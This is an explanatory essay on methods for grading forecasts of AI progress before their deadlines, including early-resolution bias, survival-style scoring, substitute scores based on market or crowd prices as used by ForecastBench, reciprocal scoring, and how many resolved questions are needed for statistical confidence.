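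Metaculus tries to remove the incentive to forecast too high early on by using "score truncation". It averages a forecaster's score over every day until the scheduled closing date, and counts the remaining days as zero if the event happens early. Without those zeros, a forecaster could gain by predicting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve yes, and lowering the prediction towards the end. Truncation corrects the total score, but forecasters still receive their points sooner when an event happens early.

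Giving no credit until the deadline removes the incentive, and Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most areas because it is simple. They concede that it works less well outside formal contests, because if a public figure's prediction on social media soon comes true, people will admire it at once, whatever the official scoring rule is.

### When the open claims were due

Early graders can reasonably reply that a claim still open in August carries information if the forecaster said when the event was likely. A milestone's absence in August counts against the forecast if the forecaster expected it in spring, but means very little if they expected it in December.

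Cotra gave a 5% chance of reaching one of her extreme milestones by the end of 2026: an AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every domain. The main route she saw to it began with AI research being automated in the middle of that year. If that automation hasn't happened by autumn, a reader can fairly lower the 5%, even though the claim is still open.

She gave only year-end odds for the ten tasks, so judging whether AI is ahead of her forecast in mid-August requires an assumption about timing. The simplest assumption is that each task has a constant rate of arrival. If a task has probability p of arriving by the end of the period, the chance that it doesn't arrive in that time is 1 − p. At a constant rate, the chance that it hasn't arrived after a share s of the period is (1 − p) to the power s.

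By 13 August, about 60% of the period had passed. An 80% claim had a 0.2^0.6, or 38%, chance of still being open and a 62% chance of being done. A 20% claim had a 13% chance of being done. With five claims of each kind, the expected number done was 5 × (0.62 + 0.13), or about 3.7.

A constant rate is probably wrong for these tasks, though. Cotra chose tasks she was pretty sure AI could not do in January, and AI improved over the year, so successes should have been more likely later. If the rate instead rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the accumulated risk grows with the square of time, and the exponent becomes 0.6² = 0.36. The expected number done by mid-August then falls to about 2.6.

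By the same calculation, Cotra's odds imply that AI would finish four tasks about 67% of the way through the period if it progressed at a constant rate. If it had finished four after 60%, it was moving about 12% faster than expected.

| | Constant rate | Rate rising in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an 80% task is done by mid-August | 62% | 44% |
| Chance that a 20% task is done by mid-August | 13% | 8% |
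| Expected number done out of ten | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Implied speed if four are done | 12% faster | 37% faster |
| Implied speed if two are done | 56% slower | 15% slower |

Cotra's estimate of 30% to 50% is defensible, since the generous reading with a rising rate gives 37%. But with a constant rate, the same four successes mean AI was roughly on schedule, and on the strict reading AI was behind schedule under either assumption. Her verdict of "faster" therefore depends on how she judged the doubtful cases and on a timing assumption she never stated. With only ten tasks, chance alone could also change the count by one or two.

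No single curve fits all ten tasks. For example, nobody could solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad before the competition in July. If that task had its full 80% chance of being done by mid-August, the expected number of completed tasks would rise to 3.9 under the constant rate and 2.9 under the rising rate.

### How survival analysis treats unfinished cases

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know when those patients will die, but they know each lived to the end of the study. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. If the researchers dropped them, only the patients who died during the study would remain, and the disease would look deadlier than it is.

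Survival analysis keeps every patient and uses what the researchers observed. For a patient who died in month 14, it takes the probability the model gave to death in month 14. For a patient still alive when the study ended in month 24, it takes the probability the model gave to survival beyond month 24.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends this idea to other scores, including the Brier score. The method converts the forecast into a forecast of what an observer could have seen by the cut-off, then applies an ordinary proper score to it. For an AI milestone, the possible observations in August would be the date it happened or "not yet".

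If the cut-off date varies, the method requires that date to be independent of when the event happens, given what the forecaster already knew. Graders of AI forecasts can easily break this condition. Cotra, for instance, went back to her ten tasks after a burst of mathematical results. Someone who grades after a run of good news is likely to see a better record than usual. Announcing the grading date in January would prevent this.

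The log score makes open claims especially simple to score, because it can be split at today's date. For example, an 80% claim with a constant rate has a 38% chance of still being open on 13 August. If it is, the forecaster scores ln 0.38 = −0.97 on that day. If the claim then fails, the forecaster gets a second score for the remaining months. The chance of failing, given that the claim was open in August, is 0.20/0.38, or about 53%, which scores −0.64. The two scores add up to −1.61, the log score for an 80% claim that fails.

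If the claim has come true by August, the first part is ln 0.62 = −0.48 and there is no second part. The grader can therefore score all ten claims in August, resolved or open, without early-resolution bias. However, the first part is the log score on a different question, whether the event will have happened by 13 August, and that question needs its own probability. With the rising rate, a claim still open in August would score −0.58 instead of −0.97.

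In medicine, researchers can often estimate the timing from many similar patients. Lehmann points out that a set of forecasts may concern different events, with no such population to learn from. For example, there are no earlier cases from which to estimate when an AI will first plan a wedding, so the timing has to come from the forecaster.

### Forecasts spread over dates

Forecasters can give a probability for each of several dates. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of March, 30% by June, 55% by September and 80% by December. At the end of September, a grader can score the first three probabilities whether or not the milestone has been reached.

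| Probability by | Brier if it happened in July | Brier if still open at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| End of March: 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| End of June: 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| End of September: 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average so far | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The deadline for each number in the table has passed, so the grader follows Lehmann's rule and still gets a result before December. Lehmann calls forecasts that spread probability over time "the superior approach".

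With enough dates, the average becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors over every moment. An early grade includes only the errors up to today's date. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, apply such scores to flood and wind forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They also show that medians and other percentiles can be scored soundly before all the events have happened, but the average expected date cannot. The average expected date depends on how late the latest cases turn out to be, which isn't known yet. An AI forecaster who wants an interim grade should therefore publish a median date or, better, several percentiles.

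*AI 2027* partly meets this standard. Its predictions have dates, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could fairly grade a score predicted for mid-2025 once mid-2025 had passed, whether reality was ahead of the prediction or behind it. This is an advantage over a list whose predictions all fall due on 31 December. But the scenario describes one path and gives no probabilities for its dates, so a grader can compare its pace with that of real events but can't give it a Brier or log score.

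Each probability in a dated forecast also needs to be scored on its own date, which removes an incentive to predict events too early. Hoga and Lehmann prove that if forecasters receive their score when the event happens, and value credit less the later it comes, they do best by shifting their probabilities towards earlier dates. For example, someone who thinks an event is certain to happen this year and equally likely on any day should give a 50% chance that it happens in the first half. If credit loses about 18% of its value over the year, they benefit most by saying about 52%.

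### The price of waiting

Waiting is less of a drawback when deadlines are close. All ten tasks on Cotra's list are due on 31 December, so under Lehmann's rule none of them counts until January. A reader who wants to judge her as a forecaster in August has to wait less than five months. Staggered deadlines help further, because readers can score the early predictions while the later ones are still open.

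Waiting is a serious drawback for forecasts that look much further ahead. Lehmann gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck an area where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. This single apparent failure doesn't show that the forecasts as a whole were too low, and the 30 years don't end until 2038. Lehmann accepts that decisions can't always wait that long, and suggests that a grader might then assume a constant yearly risk. That makes an interim judgment possible, but it is only as good as the assumption.

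Even after a deadline passes, it can be unclear how wrong a prediction was. Cotra predicted that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the actual figure at about $30.5 billion. She had multiplied a starting figure of about $4.5 billion that the organisers supplied. A friend who looked into it thought the true starting figure was nearer $6.4 billion, which would mean she was only somewhat too pessimistic about growth.

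The strongest reason to wait with a list like hers is that judging it early requires information she didn't publish. Someone who wants to know in August how AI is doing can still look at the individual results. To say whether AI is ahead of her forecast, they should also state the timing they assumed and show how the answer changes under a different assumption. Forecasters could make most of this work unnecessary by giving, in January, the probability that each claim will have come true by the end of June.

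## The case for scoring open claims against a substitute for the outcome

Readers who want to judge a whole list in August can score the author's probabilities against the best available estimate of how the claims will turn out, such as a market price or the median forecast of a good group. If an author gave an AI milestone a 70% chance in January and the prediction market price implies 60% by August, the substitute Brier score is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

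If the crowd's probability c is right, an author who published f can expect a final Brier score of c(1 − c) + (f − c)². The first term is the same for every author, so the second term, which is the substitute score, should put authors in the right order. With the crowd at 60%, forecasts of 70% and 30% get substitute scores of 0.01 and 0.09 and expected final scores of 0.25 and 0.33, a gap of 0.08 in both cases.

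Leaving out c(1 − c) makes forecasts on open claims look more accurate than they are. A grader who averages open and resolved claims together should add it back, or authors with many open claims will gain an unfair advantage.

A good crowd can also correct early-resolution bias. In the earlier example of a hundred claims forecast at 30%, 22 had come true by July and 43 were still open. If the crowd gives each open claim about a 19% chance, it expects about eight more to come true. That makes 30 in all, as forecast, so the forecaster no longer looks too cautious.

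### ForecastBench's rule for open questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has used a substitute score in ForecastBench, its ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast. The test uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Some questions concern published data, such as the monthly number of protests in Niger. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and can stay open for years.

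Under the original rule, a forecast's score on an open market question was its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. The score changed every night until the platform resolved the question, when the outcome replaced the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues thought this gave a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to move closer to the truth as the deadline approaches.

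Later ForecastBench data provides some support for this. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two market prices for each of 3,175 resolved questions. The price ten days before forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date scored 0.0767. But the argument is much weaker for questions with years left to run, such as one in ForecastBench about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, because the crowd's forecast today can be inaccurate even though the crowd will eventually know the answer.

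People did better than AI in the first results. The Institute recruited 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and their median forecast had an overall Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best AI system. The superforecasters scored 0.074 on the 76 market forecasts in this comparison, some of which were for questions still open.

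The best AI systems had seen the crowd's forecasts for the market questions. The most accurate system that had not seen them scored 0.136 overall. Some of the difference between this system and the best ones may reflect the value of the crowd's information, but some may come from the scoring rule, which compared forecasts on open questions with a later forecast by the same crowd.

ForecastBench appears to have dropped the rule since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a newer method that adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only their 57 resolved questions. Their Brier score on those was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. That lead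 converts to 75.58 on the leaderboard's scale, and the published figure was 75.6. Such a close match would be surprising if open questions still counted, though it is only indirect evidence of the current rule.

The market price therefore still affects the scores, but no longer stands in for the outcome. Under the old rule, a forecast that matched the crowd's latest number got the best possible score, zero. Matching the market still gives zero under the new rule, but a forecaster who is closer to the outcome than the market gets a negative score, which is better.

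The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected themselves after readers objected. The index rewards exaggerated confidence when there is only one question, but the distortion becomes small over hundreds of questions.

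### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI had the best overall score of any AI and was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

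The statistics are weaker than the headline might suggest. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results neither rule out equal accuracy nor establish it, since a real difference can easily go undetected in noisy data. The Institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

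The Institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation across different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, made this its main complaint in *Not So Fast*, arguing that AI developers had spent two years improving their systems while the human score stayed the same. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. That seems a little unfair to the original study, in which they could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise.

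A Metaculus contest avoids the frozen baseline by using new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. The two groups were probably close on these questions, but the sample was too noisy to show which was ahead.

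### Entrants who copied the price

Good Judgment also asked whether the leading AI systems were making their own forecasts or repeating market prices. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Under ForecastBench's original rule, it would have scored almost perfectly on any open question whose price had barely moved.

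Dominus examined the 527 entrants that had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because some entrants will beat the market by luck when hundreds try. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus thinks those two deserve separate attention because others had singled them out before the analysis.

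Dominus slightly overstates the result in saying that the 442 did worse than the price they received. The test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price they received in the instructions was ten days older and less accurate. A separate count on the public leaderboard uses that older price, and 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than copying it would have. So the criticism holds for most entrants, though the margin is smaller than the headline number implies.

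The Institute tested the same models on the same questions with and without the price. By Dominus's calculation, their median Brier Index was 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always forecasting 50%. With the price, the median rose to 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse.

Even a score based entirely on real outcomes can mislead when the mix of questions changes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April that superforecasters had a market score of 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The average market question in ForecastBench had become harder, which lowered everyone's score.

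### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Many claims on lists of AI predictions have no market price. A grader who wants a substitute for the outcome must then collect forecasts, and the forecasters need a reason to be careful about questions that may stay open for years.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. Suppose one team's median for an AI milestone is 12%. A forecaster on the other team who predicted a median of 15% gets a Brier-style score of (0.15 − 0.12)² = 0.0009 as soon as both teams have answered. A grader can then use the medians in place of the outcome.

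The method assumes that the easiest way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer. This fails if the teams collude, or if everyone expects everyone else to make the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make both strategies impractical or unattractive. They report that success at reciprocal scoring is highly correlated with accuracy about real events, at least in the short run. That is encouraging for lists of AI claims due within two years, but reciprocal scoring doesn't protect against a mistake that both teams share.

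They call this a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it proves useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes. Waiting for the answers is still the gold standard, a term Paleka and colleagues also use when discussing how to evaluate AI forecasters. Karger and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question together, so that forecasters get feedback now and a real score later.

Reciprocal scoring builds on earlier methods that also do without outcomes:

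- **Proxy scoring rules** put an estimate, such as a later crowd forecast, into an ordinary score in place of the outcome. ForecastBench's original rule did this with the Brier score.
- **Peer prediction** pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's answers to the same question. It assumes that their information is related because both have learned something about the truth. A group that always gives the same uninformative answer can defeat simple versions.
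- **Bayesian truth serum** asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

If a proxy rule scores a forecast f by its squared distance from the crowd's later forecast c, the expected score is (f − average of c)² + variance of c, where lower is better. Forecasters can't change the variance, so they do best by publishing the average forecast they expect from the crowd. This matches their own belief only if they think the crowd will be right on average. Random errors in the crowd's forecast therefore do little harm apart from adding noise, but a predictable error gives forecasters a reason to misreport.

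Bayesian truth serum scores an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted, so that the majority view doesn't win automatically. Suppose 30% of a panel thinks AI will plan a wedding by December, but everyone predicted that only 15% would think so. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, so the minority answer scores higher. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. It also needs a sizeable group to answer the same questions, so nobody can apply it afterwards to a single author's list.

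### Checking probabilities against each other

Some mistakes can be found without a crowd forecast or an outcome. Suppose an author gives a 30% chance that some AI model will score above 90% on a test this year, but a 20% chance that one will score above 80%. Any model that scores above 90% also scores above 80%, so the second probability should be at least 30%.

Changing both to 25% improves the author's total Brier score whatever happens:

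| Best score on the test | Total with 30% and 20% | Total with 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or below | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Above 90% | 1.130 | 1.125 |

A grader can make this criticism the day the list appears, and no later event can overturn it. Other checks are just as simple. A milestone can't be less likely by December than by June, and the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one.

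In a related test in 2024, ForecastBench asked AI systems for the probability of every combination of two events, such as a recession together with a record high for the stock market. With these combinations included, the best system had a Brier score of 0.130, much worse than the superforecasters' 0.076. The superforecasters hadn't answered the combined questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated, which should have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage.

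Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of skill. Someone can pass without knowing anything about AI by giving every yes-or-no claim and its opposite a 50% chance, and someone who is consistently far too sceptical will pass too. The checks are more useful for finding careless forecasts than for choosing between two careful authors who disagree.

### When the crowd is wrong about AI

A substitute score penalises disagreement with the crowd, and in AI the crowd has often been wrong in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The blog counts as one of their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year.

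Imagine an author who had said 40%, and another who had copied the crowd's 5%:

| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 5%, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.90 |

The copier ranks first when scored against the substitute but last when scored against the outcome. In a similar case from a 2022 tournament, superforecasters reportedly gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it by then. Scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, a 40% forecast would have received 0.14 and a copy of theirs 0, where lower is better. Scored against the outcome, the 40% forecast would have received 0.36 and the copy 0.95.

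A single surprise doesn't prove that 40% was the better forecast, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. On average, the substitute ranks two forecasts correctly when the crowd's probability and the true probability are on the same side of the midpoint between the forecasts, which is 22.5% here. If the true chance was 10%, the crowd was too low but the copier still had the better forecast. If it was 30%, the substitute ranked the worse forecast higher.

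Some experts the blog cites think the repeated misses could be one large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together, and they expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. On either view, an unusually bullish author may have been right for years while scoring poorly against the substitute. This is a serious problem because people often read such authors for their disagreement with the consensus.

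Scoring against a substitute also encourages authors to misstate their beliefs. An author who thinks a claim has a 40% chance of coming true but expects the crowd to stay at 5% will get the best score by publishing 5%. If every author did this, readers would learn nothing from the list that they couldn't get from the market.

### When the crowd can still help

The numbers above assume that the crowd's forecast doesn't change. If it rises from 5% in January to 50% in August, an author's January forecast of 40% scores 0.01 and the copied 5% scores 0.20. The author who anticipated the change now gets the better score, months before the deadline. A fair substitute should therefore use the crowd's current forecast rather than its forecast on the publication date.

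Scoring against a substitute works best when evidence accumulates gradually, as with a company's revenue or the number of data centres under construction. It works less well for sudden results, such as the jump in FrontierMath scores in December 2024, because a crowd that didn't foresee the jump couldn't adjust its forecast until the result came out.

There is also decent evidence that crowds are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some high-stakes areas. Good average calibration doesn't show whether the crowd is right about a particular AI milestone, so a grader should give more weight to the crowd's record on similar AI questions.

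Crowd forecasts can also be too high. Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus forecasters tended to overstate the chances of unscheduled events, which include most AI milestones. A grader who raises every crowd forecast because AI has surprised people before could easily make some of them less accurate.

AI forecasters may make it easier to find a crowd. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, while AI forecasters can answer almost anything. A grader could ask several AI forecasters about every item on a list, including the child's birthday party. But AI forecasters seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking an AI forecaster to assume a fast-progress view doesn't fix this, because the forecaster raises all its AI estimates without really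 working out what that view implies.

A large gap between an author's forecast and the crowd's is still a good reason to ask for an explanation. If an author gives 60% to a milestone that informed forecasters put at 3%, the author may have misread the claim, missed some news or found an argument everyone else has overlooked. Readers can look into this in August, and a grader can publish the gap beside the claim without averaging it into the author's score.

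## How many resolved questions are needed to show a trend

A short record can look good or bad by luck, whether graders score claims early, wait for deadlines or use substitute scores. How many resolved claims are needed depends on what the reader wants to learn. Six can sometimes show that a forecaster leans in one direction. It takes about 36 to show that claims given an 80% chance come true only 60% of the time, and usually hundreds to show that one forecaster is better than another.

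These figures use the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. A result is significant at the 5% level if luck alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies statistics to tests of language models, calculates how many questions a test needs from the significance level, the power and the smallest difference worth detecting.

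### Misses on the same side

The truth should exceed an honest median about half the time, so each outcome is like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test counts how many outcomes fall on each side of the medians and ignores how far away they are. If the medians are honest and the outcomes independent, the chance that all n outcomes fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, where the 2 allows for either side. That is 6.3% for five outcomes and 3.1% for six, so a significant result at the 5% level requires at least six outcomes. It requires at least nine if one outcome falls on the opposite side from the rest, and twelve if two do.

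Six resolved questions are enough to show a trend only if the forecaster's bias is extreme or the grader is lucky. Suppose a forecaster is so cautious about AI that 80% of outcomes exceed their median forecasts. All six outcomes will then exceed the medians only 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, the grader needs 20 outcomes, with at least 15 on the same side of the medians counting as a trend.

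Cotra's list for 2026 has only five medians. Even if all five turn out too low, the result won't be significant at the 5% level in a sign test. *AI 2027* has 15 graded predictions for 2025. The median prediction progressed at 84% of the scenario's pace, so at least eight ran slower than the scenario, but twelve would be needed for significance. The test would also apply only if the scenario's figures were meant as medians.

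For yes-or-no claims, a grader can compare the number that came true with the sum of the stated probabilities. Cotra's ten tasks add up to five expected successes. Each task has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total has a standard deviation of √1.6, or about 1.3. If her odds are right and the tasks are independent, AI has a 96% chance of completing between three and seven of them by the end of December. Only a count outside that range would be significant evidence that her odds were too high or too low.

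### Four out of five

Checking calibration takes more resolved claims, because a forecaster can be wrong about the odds and still get most claims right. Suppose someone's 80% claims come true 60% of the time. The chance that at least four out of five come true is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 34%. For a forecaster whose 80% claims do come true 80% of the time, the chance is only 74%.

Getting exactly four out of five predictions right is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster whose true rate is 80% has a 41% chance of this result, and one whose true rate is 60% has a 26% chance, so it is about 1.6 times as likely for the better forecaster. A reader can reasonably think only slightly better of the forecaster after seeing it.

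To tell the two rates apart with 80% power, the gap between them must be large compared with the random variation under both. The usual formula is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Out of 36 claims, about 29 should come true if the forecaster is calibrated and about 22 if the true rate is 60%. If the true rate is 70%, the gap is half as wide and the grader needs about 137 claims.

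All these claims must have the same stated probability, or close to it. Cotra gave only five tasks an 80% chance. A grader could combine them with her five 20% tasks by treating each 20% task as an 80% claim that it won't be done. That helps to detect overconfidence, which would make both groups of claims wrong more often than she expected. But it hides a general tendency to overestimate progress. Fewer tasks than she expected would be done in both groups, so the original 80% claims would be wrong more often and the reversed claims right more often, and the two errors would cancel.

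Claims about drastic events take even longer to judge. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 5% chance, and those probabilities are correct, there is a 60% chance that none happens. If the true probability of each is 10%, twice the forecast, there is still a 35% chance that none happens.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability p, and a rival states p + d. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rival's Brier score minus the better forecaster's is

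(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X).

On average X equals p, so the last term averages zero and the rival's expected disadvantage is d². The last term also supplies all the luck. Its variance is 4d²p(1 − p), so over n independent questions the average gap has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, d² must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard deviations. Solving for n gives

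n ≈ 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)/d².

| True probability | Rival's error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 785 |
| 50% | 20 points | 196 |
| 80% | 10 points | 502 |
| 5% | 5 points | 597 |

Halving the rival's error quadruples the number of questions. The expected gap falls to a quarter, but the noise falls only by half.

A worse forecaster is more likely to beat a better one when there are fewer questions. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that on questions with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities if there are 100 questions, and a 2% chance if there are 400.

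Nobody knows the true odds in practice, but MacKay gives a rule that doesn't require them. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. For forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points over 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than about 0.02 is hard to attribute to luck. MacKay won the York mathematics department's prediction contest for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

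The same calculation applies to a forecaster trying to beat a market. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a way to compare AI forecasters with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. They assume 50-50 questions on which the two forecasts differ by 15 percentage points, and use a one-sided statistical test, which checks only whether the AI does better. Detecting an average edge of 0.02 in Brier score then takes 348 questions, and detecting 0.01 takes 1,392. They advise against drawing any conclusions about rankings from fewer than about 140 questions.

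The table also includes an edge of 0.1, which needs only 14 questions. But when the forecasts are 15 points apart, an edge that large means the market is typically off by about 41 points and the forecaster by about 26. A short record can therefore identify the better forecaster only when at least one of the two makes very large errors.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated AI forecasters over 350 questions. Three of the forecasters based their forecasts on the true probabilities, with some error. All three finished slightly ahead of the market, but none of the leads was significant.

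Even a long record of resolved questions can fail to show a difference between two forecasters if the grader compares them the wrong way. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns against calculating a separate interval for each forecaster's Brier score and checking whether the two overlap. Most of the variation in each score comes from the outcomes, which both forecasters share. It is better to average the differences between their scores on each question.

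For example, suppose 100 events each have an 80% chance, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 70%. The better forecaster's average score has a 95% interval of about ±0.047. The interval for the difference between the two forecasters' averages is only ±0.016, but that is still wider than the expected difference of 0.01.

### When claims come true together

All these figures assume the claims are independent. AI claims often aren't, because faster general progress makes many of them more likely at once.

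Suppose n results each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is nv from the individual results plus n(n − 1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent results would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If a list has 38 resolved claims and the correlation r between them is 0.1, m is 38/4.7, or about eight. Adding more claims of the same kind barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here.

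A plausible difference between years can produce a correlation of 0.1 between claims. Suppose each claim has a 50% chance of coming true overall, but 66% in a year of fast progress and 34% in a slow one. If fast and slow years are equally likely, the correlation between any two claims is 0.1. The correlation for a real list has to be guessed, and it is probably higher between benchmark scores than between a revenue figure and a poll.

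Correlation is especially damaging to the sign test. Suppose a forecaster's six medians are unbiased, but each outcome depends equally on a surprise that affects all of AI and a surprise of its own. An outcome exceeds its median when its own surprise is greater than minus the shared one. If all the surprises are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, all six outcomes exceed their medians only when minus the shared surprise is the smallest of seven such draws, which has a probability of 1/7. All six fall short with the same probability. An unbiased forecaster will therefore miss on the same side all six times with a probability of 2/7, or 29%, compared with 3% if the outcomes were independent. It would take 40 misses, all on the same side, to bring that probability below 5%.

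For Cotra's ten tasks, a correlation of 0.1 widens the range of unremarkable results from three to seven successes to two to eight.

When a grader compares two forecasters, the effect of correlated outcomes depends on how the forecasters disagree. If one gives higher probabilities on every claim, a year of fast AI progress helps that forecaster on all of them, and the correlation has its full effect. If each is higher on half the claims, a fast year helps both about equally and the effects largely cancel. A grader can therefore sometimes learn from one year's results who judges individual AI developments better, but can learn much less about whether optimists or sceptics judge the overall speed of AI better.

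Metaculus corrects for correlation by giving related questions less weight. It asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm a type of mpox infection by the end of 2024. If the disease spread, many answers would be yes, so the questions were worth more than one independent question but less than 15. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 independent ones, and 64 count as about six. A repeated question gets a weight of 1/2 the second time it is asked and 1/3 the third time.

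Metaculus acknowledges that people could reasonably choose other weights, but giving every related question full weight is clearly worse. The choice of weights can matter even in a long contest. In September 2024, weighting moved one bot that had answered more than 100 questions from 18th place to 36th.

When questions are correlated, forecasters can also gain by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 election. Answering as if one candidate were certain to win gives a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of first place than giving honest probabilities. When many forecasters compete, the winner's score therefore probably overstates their skill. An author who assumes fast AI progress in every forecast is making a similar bet, though perhaps out of sincere belief.

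One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each, so that one big event can't determine the overall result. If each of five yearly lists of 38 claims counts as only eight independent claims, and the years are independent of one another, the five lists together count as 40. That is enough for a useful check on calibration, but comparing forecasters usually takes many more.

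### Checking a running record

People also check AI forecasts repeatedly as claims resolve, and they are most likely to comment when the record looks striking. This makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a grader applies the sign test to an unbiased forecaster after every new outcome and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false alarm is 5.5% after nine independent outcomes and about 11% after twenty, and it continues to rise with further checking.

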